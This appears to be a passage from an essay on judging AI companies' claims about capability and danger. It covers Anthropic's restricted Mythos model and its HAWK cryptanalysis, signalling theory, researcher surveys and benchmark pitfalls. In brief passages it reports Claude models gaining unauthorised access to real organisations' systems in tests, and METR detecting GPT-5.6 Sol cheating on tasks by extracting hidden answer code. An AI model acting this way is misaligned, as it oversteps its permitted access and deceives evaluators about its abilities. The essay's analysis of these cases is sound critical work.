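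Some of the praise came from partners that had received free access and had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison are better evidence. They support Anthropic's central claim about exploits but do not prove its claim of a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'".

### The HAWK result

In July, Anthropic published a result that outsiders could check more easily. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model had taken about 60 hours, and around $100,000, to find a way to roughly halve HAWK's effective key strength. The researcher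 supervising it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

Halving the key strength cuts the work of breaking a key by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the discovery put no one's data at risk.

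HAWK's designers received the attack from Anthropic in June. They confirmed the result and withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published it, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Their confirmation is unusually strong evidence because they had the most to lose by agreeing and good reason to look for a mistake.

Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model had made the best known attack of its type on a weakened version of the cipher 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remained far from practical and did not affect the full cipher. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by an outside cryptographer, described the two results as "very different in quality". Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that the AES result was correct.

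The HAWK result makes it harder to believe that Anthropic made up its model's security skills for publicity. It doesn't confirm what the company said in April, though, because finding a weakness in a mathematical design is a different skill from exploiting a programming error.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme by withholding its best model, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The loss was limited because Anthropic kept selling its older models and the restriction on its best abilities did not last long. In June, about nine weeks after the announcement, it released Mythos 5, an improved version, and Fable 5, which had safeguards to block the most dangerous hacking so that Anthropic could sell it more widely. The government forced both off the market for more than two weeks. A company also loses less by limiting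 a model if it lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants it.

The programme also had commercial benefits. Several partners were among the world's largest buyers of software and computing, and they got to try the model before their competitors. The free use probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million, since list prices normally include a profit. Two partners, Amazon and Google, owned stakes in Anthropic, so they would gain if its reputation grew. The announcement also made Anthropic a major topic of discussion for governments just before it raised more money from investors.

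The restriction may still have been sincere. A company that wants to protect the world's most important software has to work with the companies that make it, and those companies are also very good customers. The list of partners would therefore have been much the same whether the motive was safety or sales.

The list left out people who may have needed the help more than Apple did, such as the staff of a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, but it still decided who got in, which was part of Altman's complaint. In October 2026 it widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels, each with looser restrictions on its most capable models.

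### OpenAI restricts its own model

On May 7, sixteen days after Altman's remarks, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests related to hacking. It offered the model only to critical infrastructure defenders it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's partners included Cisco and CrowdStrike, which were also partners in Anthropic's programme.

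OpenAI was therefore also choosing its customers and restricting a product because of what hackers might do with it. Its approach was more open in one important way, since anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had stricter safeguards, whereas the public could not use Mythos Preview in any form. Altman could defend this policy without contradicting himself because he had accepted that some safety concerns were real and had objected to keeping AI in the hands of a few. But he could hardly keep suggesting that vetting customers was mainly a marketing trick.

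In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. This is weaker evidence of what OpenAI itself believed, because the government had asked for the limit.

By then OpenAI was openly competing on the same dangerous skill. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. The lead means little because Epoch AI considered the test nearly exhausted. Still, it would be strange for OpenAI to advertise a narrow lead over Mythos 5 if that model's abilities were only a marketing story.

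The wide availability of GPT-5.5 is also the best argument that Anthropic was too cautious. At the end of April, Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found the model comparable to Mythos, but anyone could use it. Sceptics noted that no catastrophe had followed. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and AISI had not yet reported on the stronger version of Mythos Preview. Still, Anthropic's restriction may have given defenders only a few extra weeks, and nobody knows how many attacks, if any, it prevented.

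### Why the two cases turned out differently

OpenAI's prediction about GPT-2 depended much more on how people would choose to behave than Anthropic's prediction about Mythos Preview did. OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could write believable fake news, but the danger depended on whether people would find this useful enough to change what they did. Mostly they didn't, at least with a model that unreliable. Criminals and spies, however, already break into computers, and a working exploit is worth money to them as soon as they have it. Once testers had shown that Mythos Preview could write exploits and carry out long attacks, the main uncertainty was how well it would do against good defences.

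The claims about Mythos Preview were also easier to test than those about GPT-2. A program either breaks into a system or fails, and a maintainer can check whether a reported flaw is real. In February 2019, nobody had a comparable way to measure how much harm a text generator would do to public debate.

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model was too dangerous to release, got worldwide coverage, and heard critics call the announcement a stunt. Those reactions began before most of the evidence was available, and they would have been much the same if Mythos Preview had turned out to be ordinary.

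An example with invented numbers shows how independent tests can be stronger evidence than headlines. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a withheld model is as capable as its developer says. If the announcement would make headlines whether or not the claim is true, seeing the headlines leaves the chance at 50%. Now suppose an independent tester would see a record-breaking result 60% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were exaggerated. If the tester sees one, the chance rises to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

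The nearest equivalent for GPT-2 was the Cornell experiment, published some months after the announcement. Readers often believed the model's articles, but the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would bother to spread them.

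## Whether the warnings are sincere and how far to discount them

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview came with evidence that outsiders could test. Most executives' warnings lack such evidence, and nobody can safely test whether AI could end humanity. Listeners therefore have to rely on the word of executives who are selling AI products.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company's next model could take over a hospital's computers without human help. The company's chief executive then says that it could. How far this should change your mind depends on how likely the executive was to say it if it is true, and how likely if it is false:

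odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose you think a warning has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Suppose also that the executive would give it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because it brings in attention either way. Multiplying the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, raises them to 0.375, which is a 27% chance (0.375 ÷ 1.375). An engineer with nothing to gain might also give the warning 90% of the time if it were true, but only 20% of the time if it were false, by honest mistake. Hearing it from the engineer instead would raise your estimate from 20% to 53%.

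| What you learn | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An executive who would say it regardless makes the claim | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| An executive with some incentive makes it | 90% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| A disinterested engineer makes it | 90% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| An independent test supports it, after the executive with some incentive has spoken | 80% | 10% | 27% | 75% |

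The test alone would have raised the estimate from 20% to 67%, so the executive's word adds only eight percentage points. A statement from someone who stands to gain from it is still evidence, unless they would make it just as often if it were false.

If ten such executives made the claim independently, your estimate should rise to 94%. But executives who share an incentive and have read the same arguments aren't independent, so the tenth claim adds very little evidence to the first.

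These numbers are invented. In practice, the hardest one to estimate is how often the speaker would give the warning if it were false. Past false alarms help with that estimate. For example, OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 mostly didn't come true, which is a reason to discount a similar warning from the same people a bit more.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1% should move only to 1.5% after hearing the executive and to about 4% after hearing the engineer. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore agree completely about how far to trust Altman and still disagree about AI.

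### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements.

Suppose an executive knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, while to the public every value seems equally likely. The executive wants people to think it is 10 points more dangerous than it is. If people believed any exact number the executive gave, the executive would add 10 to the true one. People would learn to subtract 10, the executive would start adding 20, and eventually people would learn nothing from the numbers.

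A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the executive wants people to overestimate the danger by 10 points and says only "low" or "high", which people take to mean 15 and 65. If the true danger is 20, the executive wants people to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so says "low". If the true danger is 40, the executive wants them to believe 50 and says "high". The switch comes at 30. "Low" then covers 0 to 30, which averages 15, and "high" covers 30 to 100, which averages 65, so people interpret both words correctly. The executive says "high" too readily, but people still learn something. If the executive wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, people would learn nothing even from "low" and "high".

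Executives face no consequences for giving a higher or lower estimate of the chance of extinction, so their exact figures deserve little weight. Amodei's 10% to 25% is probably a sign that he thinks the risk is serious, but he could just as easily have said 5% to 15%.

Real listeners are worse off than those in the model because no executive knows the true risk, and the public can't be sure which way a given executive wants to exaggerate. Claims of danger may impress investors but alarm regulators, and listeners can't easily correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

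### Costly signals and statements against interest

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can be more convincing than talk. Suppose a degree adds $200,000 to a worker's lifetime pay, but costs a quick student $100,000 in fees and effort and a slow one $300,000. Only quick students gain by getting the degree, so an employer can use it to identify them, even if the university taught them nothing.

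A degree works as a signal of ability because less able students find it harder to earn. A signal of belief likewise has to require a sacrifice that someone without the belief wouldn't find worthwhile. A huge advertising campaign doesn't qualify, because a cynic can buy one as easily as a believer. Giving up shares in an AI company comes much closer to qualifying. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 loses less by giving up shares that would pay out in 2031, and may feel guilty about earning them. A cynic who was only promoting the company would be giving up the shares that the promotion was meant to make valuable.

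Statements that hurt the speaker are convincing for a similar reason. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to an absent speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Suppose an executive would admit to a dangerous flaw only 30% of the time if it existed, and 3% of the time if it didn't. If you had put the chance of a flaw at 20%, the admission should raise it to 71%, because the admission is ten times as likely if the flaw exists.

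Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he said in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Critics can call the risk estimate an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's technology. The admission about the plan is harder to explain as advertising, because customers and regulators would both like to hear that there is one.

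Anthropic also reported some of its own failures. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Reporting them is a fairly good sign of candour, though the organisations might have discovered the break-ins themselves, and a company usually looks better if it confesses first.

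### Researchers with no company to promote

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called theories that AI warnings are a corporate scheme "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies worry as much as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged schemes would be "incredibly dumb".

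His evidence about outside experts starts with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Most of them had no product to sell, so in the calculation above they are closer to the engineer than to the executive.

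The previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), produced a lower figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that 1,321 of them answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer was 5%. That means no more than half can have answered 10% or higher. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Researchers may have become more worried in a year, but the survey asked about extinction in several ways, so part of the change could come from comparing different questions.

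In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found much less alarm by asking a different question. In June and July 2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

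These results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a real chance that AI will one day cause human extinction and still worry most about something else. But anyone who read only Alexander's figures would think that AI researchers were more preoccupied with extinction than they are.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the earlier surveys treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, who has led them since 2016, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings. The complaint about prediction is fair, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. But fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited to their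 own survey completed it, and those who did may not be typical.

They also found that researchers who worked at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. One would expect the opposite if working in the industry gave people a reason to exaggerate those risks. However, most of these people were ordinary researchers rather than executives, who have more to gain from publicity.

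*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. In the second case, the correlation would be weak evidence that the arguments are good.

More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier model development. That suggests concern has spread, although a researcher could want a slowdown or halt because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

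Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023. Alexander writes that neither had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Still, both men could have made a lot of money by praising AI, and they are about as close to disinterested experts as this debate has. They have also been colleagues for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met.

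### People who were worried before they had a stake

In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risks of superintelligence with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He had no job in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Altman's 2015 blog posts also came before OpenAI was founded.

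Whether the worry or the company came first matters, because people's beliefs tend to drift towards their interests without their noticing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated this in a 1995 experiment. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and assigned one to the injured man and the other to the driver he was suing. They asked both to predict what a judge would award, and offered a small payment for accuracy. Students on the injured man's side predicted about $18,600 more than their opponents when they knew their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 more when they learned their roles afterwards.

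Amodei already feared AI in 2013, before he had a company whose interests could bias him. This is good evidence that those interests did not create his fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because people who believe AI will be enormously powerful are the most likely to start AI companies.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 technologists think AI could transform or destroy the world. If 2% of these believers start AI companies, and only 0.02% of the other 9,500 do, there will be ten founders who believe this and about two who don't. Most founders would then be believers, although only one technologist in twenty is. This would happen whether or not the believers were right, so the founders' sincerity is almost no evidence about AI itself.

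A belief that someone held before they had a stake in AI is also less open to the suspicion of self-interest, but this doesn't extend to conclusions they reached later. Amodei feared early on that companies would race one another, and he went on to found a company that competes in that race. He may have concluded that AI is dangerous before he had a stake in it, but he profits from his conclusion that he should run a leading AI company.

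Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises this step in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander had defended a plan in which the more responsible companies build extremely powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this is much the same in practice as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because both rest on the assumption that "we are the good guys" and therefore have to go faster.

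The plan explains how someone can fear AI and build it anyway, which Merchant thought was a sign of insincerity. But it also gives a founder who sincerely fears AI a reason to do what an ambitious founder would want to do even without that fear. An executive's claim that AI is dangerous should therefore be discounted less than the claim that usually follows it, that the executive's own company is the right one to build it.

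Another episode from 2017 suggests that people at OpenAI did not see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise money. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley told executives that a coalition of AI companies might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how they would raise more money and how they would win. Brockman apparently did not think the warning itself could help raise money. But this is one man's memory of a meeting years earlier, and Hedley was proposing cooperation with rivals, not a publicity campaign.

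### Insiders who left

Several people have left AI companies and continued to warn about AI, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

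Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so it doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence of sincerity.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he would gain if frightening posts made AI companies in general more valuable. But someone who believed that such posts had this effect would have waited two more months to collect the Anthropic shares before posting.

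Coxon is also more credible because he did not make a more dramatic accusation, as someone who wanted only attention might have. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future.

David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubted that Coxon had given up much by leaving and predicted that he would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. Karpf may be right, and a post with more than 115 million views brings other rewards, but few nonprofit jobs pay as much as shares in a company approaching an IPO could be worth.

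These departures are strong evidence against the idea that the warnings are a company plot, since no marketing department would ask an employee to resign and accuse the company of gambling with people's lives. They are weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Alexander says dozens of people have left to raise the alarm, but the leading companies employ thousands. If 1% of 4,000 employees left in fear, there would be 40 resignations even if everyone else thought the danger was small. The people who stay don't usually announce that they feel fine, and their silence is weak evidence that they do, because they have shares to lose by speaking.

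### Sincere warnings can still be advertising

The government forced Anthropic's best models off the market in June, which gives some support to Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish. But companies often try foolish things. More importantly, the argument works only against critics who think there is a plot.

Karpf accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them, but argues that the warnings produce another round of marketing hype anyway. Serazio's argument that danger helps sell the product also allows for sincere speakers. On this view, a company can employ people with many different honest opinions and publicize whichever one suits it at the time. A listener who checked only whether each speaker was sincere would miss this selection.

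Karpf also writes that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, where worry about superintelligence spread early. He thinks its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. If he is right, a hundred warnings from this community should count as only a few. Alexander is one of its best-known writers, and he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over, so the witnesses he lists are less independent of him and of one another than they appear.

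But the theory explains some people's warnings much better than others'. Hinton and Bengio built their careers in university research, and the surveys reached thousands of researchers with no known connection to the movement. Calling a group a cult also doesn't show where its arguments go wrong.

### Sceptics have interests too

People who play down the danger may also be protecting their income. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. If governments limited training to prevent a catastrophe, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. He had doubts about the danger before that company existed, just as Amodei had fears before Anthropic did. But LeCun was already working for Meta when he expressed many of those doubts.

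The same calculation applies to reassurance. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the head of a chip company would tell the public not to worry if AI were safe, and an 80% chance if it were dangerous. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of danger should lower that estimate only to about 17% after hearing the reassurance.

Tyler Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI unregulated have promoted the story that AI warnings are a paid "psyop". He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the warnings. Those groups have an interest too, because they depend on donors who are afraid of AI.

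Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, distrusts both reassurances and warnings about AI. In September 2026 the BBC played him clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had suggested AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Altman and Huang were trying to reassure people, that Sanders was trying to terrify them, and that "None should be taken at their word." He wants federal regulation because he doesn't believe companies with trillions of dollars at stake will police themselves, but he calls the comparison with nuclear war "mere speculation".

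Marcus is a more useful source than most because that combination of views suits neither an AI company that wants to avoid rules nor one that wants to seem all-powerful. He still has some stake in the answer, since he is well known for saying that other people overrate AI. Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to be worth listening to has a stake, even if it is only their reputation.

### Why motive can't settle whether AI is dangerous

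Discovering that someone has a motive for giving a warning can take away the support their word seemed to provide, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. Suppose you hear the warning about the hospital's computers from an engineer you think is disinterested, and your estimate that it is true rises from 20% to 53%. Then you learn that the engineer owns a large stake in the company and is no more reliable than the executive. Your estimate should fall to 27%. It shouldn't fall below the original 20% unless you think the engineer is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

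Critics often go further and treat an executive's motive for giving a warning as proof that the warning is false. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer them in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They write that we can learn "a little about how much to trust the CEOs" by asking whether executives can raise money by talking about danger, but not much about the danger itself. They are not defending the executives. Before OpenAI existed, they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding it seemed foolish and likely to make things worse.

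The same rule applies to AI executives and their critics. Yudkowsky and Soares earn money from a book about extinction, but that is no reason to think its arguments are wrong, and judging those arguments requires reading them.

*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) examines the extinction argument using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between whether a statement is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is appropriate by the standards of the society in which it is made. Habermas holds that a listener may reject a statement as a strategic move if it fails on any of these counts. This rule is sensible for deciding whom to have a discussion with but bad for deciding what to believe, because a warning may be true even if the speaker doesn't mean it.

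Westerstrand and colleagues also argue that the extinction claim is mistaken because it assumes that intelligence is a property of brain matter that engineers could copy, which they consider a philosophical confusion. This is the right kind of argument, since it concerns AI rather than the people selling it, but it doesn't seem strong enough to rule out the danger. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network does the same damage whether or not it counts as intelligent.

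Motive matters most when a speaker offers only an opinion. Once Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK, the designers could check the mathematics, so Anthropic's motives made no difference. The claim that AI may cause human extinction is harder to assess because no test would settle the published arguments for it, and most people don't have the time or training to judge them. They have to rely partly on testimony, and on this question Bengio's deserves more weight than Altman's or Huang's.

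## How to check a company's claims about capability

Outsiders can check at least part of most claims about what an AI model can do, whatever the speaker's motive. The procedure below requires some patient reading of footnotes but no inside knowledge.

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Decide whether it is about what a model can do now, what models will do later, or how much harm they might cause.
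3. Find the test behind the claim, and how well people do on the same test.
4. Find out who ran the test and who paid for it.
5. Look for failures that the company left out.
6. See whether anyone else got the same result.

The first step, working out exactly what the company claimed, is often the hardest. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Nobody could judge that prediction without knowing whose code he meant and whether a line still counts after a programmer rewrites it. If he meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. In October he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a much narrower claim that outsiders could not easily check.

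The second step determines what evidence to look for. A test can settle whether a model can find flaws in a web browser today. For a prediction that AI will do most office work by 2028, which a test can't settle, the speaker's past forecasts are more useful.

### GPT-5 and the PhD-level expert

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after Altman had promoted it heavily. In July, on the podcast where he brought up the Manhattan Project, he said he had given the model a question that he had been emailed and couldn't answer. He said it answered at once, and he felt "useless relative to the AI". The night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying battle station from *Star Wars*. At the launch he said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, but GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to a PhD-level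 expert in any topic.

A claim about a feeling can't be refuted, so it needs restating in a form that can be tested. One version is that GPT-5 answers hard scientific questions as well as people with PhDs in the subject, and that earlier models did not. This is close to what GPQA Diamond measures, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI had given the test to people with PhDs in the relevant fields.

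| Who took the test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| People with PhDs | 69.7% |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | about 77% |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 85.7% |

GPT-5 beat the experts, but OpenAI had announced eleven months earlier that o1 beat them too. GPT-5 answered about five more questions correctly than o3. The test covers three sciences, not "any topic", and answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of the work that people with PhDs do.

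Coding results are a good place to check whether a company has left problems out of its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, compared with 69.1% for o3. Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, so OpenAI appeared to be just ahead. But OpenAI explained in a note that it had used only 477 of the problems, because it had not got the other 23 to work on its own systems. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all, so whether it beat Claude depended on problems that OpenAI never ran. The comparison with o3 is safer, since OpenAI left out the same problems when it tested that model.

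(Anyone who judged by the pictures did worse still. During the launch, OpenAI showed a chart on which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup".)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, records how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated this "time horizon" at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a plausible range of roughly one to four and a half hours. The estimate was about an hour and a half for o3 and five minutes for GPT-4.

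GPT-5 was a 25-fold improvement over GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, but an improvement of only about 50% over o3, which came out four months earlier. The gain over o3 was close to the existing trend. Altman's comparison with students went from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5 and skipped o3, which made the newest step look much larger than it was. GPT-5 was a real improvement, but people who already used o3 had reason to wonder whether it was the expert he had described.

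The time horizon has its own weaknesses. METR (2026) warned in January that many people overstate its precision. The hours refer to how much human labour the tasks involve, and METR cautioned that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in the collection METR draws on have public solutions. A model may have seen these in training, although it isn't clear how many of the affected tasks METR used.

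Altman oversold GPT-5, which is a reason to distrust his comparisons but is very little evidence of how good the next model would be. Many people took the disappointment over GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was running out. Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, suggested in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not have understood it.

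### How the same model can score 70% or 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result.

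That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A setup is the software that connects a model to a test. It can affect what the model sees, what tools it has and how much it remembers between moves. On ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%.

Both scores are genuine, but they answer different questions. The 100% shows what Astra can do with equipment built to suit it, which may be what matters to a business that can build such equipment. The 70.3% is the one to use when comparing models, because competitors took the test under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so a reader who compared that with Astra's 100% would put the two models in the wrong order. (Even the lower score is an enormous gain in eight months, so finding the less flattering number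 doesn't make the progress go away.)

Testers also have to decide what counts as solving a task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

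Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks legitimately, passes 15 by cheating and fails the other 25. It scores 75% if the testers count cheating as success, 60% if they count it as failure, and about 71% if they throw out those 15 tasks. A company could honestly report any of these numbers, so a reader needs to know how the cheating was counted.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of original, very difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%.

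Epoch AI disclosed on the same day that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later admitted that the group should have been more open, and said its contract had stopped it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

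Funding a test isn't cheating, and AI companies are among the few organisations with a reason to pay the specialists needed to write and check problems this hard. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But people who read about FrontierMath in November didn't know OpenAI was involved, so they couldn't take it into account.

The best response to such a conflict is to run the test again. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10%. That gap has several innocent explanations. The public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing time, and Epoch AI used a somewhat different set of problems. But the 10% figure was more useful to customers because it came from testing the product on sale.

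It would also have been a mistake to ignore FrontierMath from then on. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it in other ways. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and could review and edit the summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Both assessments are more independent than a company's own tests, but less independent than the British government's tests of Mythos Preview.

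### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the published literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, apologised and said he hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

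The word "found" was ambiguous, since a person can find a proof by inventing it or by looking it up. Restating the claim would have meant choosing between the two. Finding forgotten papers is useful, as Bubeck said, but it is a much smaller achievement than solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's staff had an obvious incentive to believe the more exciting version, and they could have asked Bloom before announcing it.

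### Proofs that a computer can check

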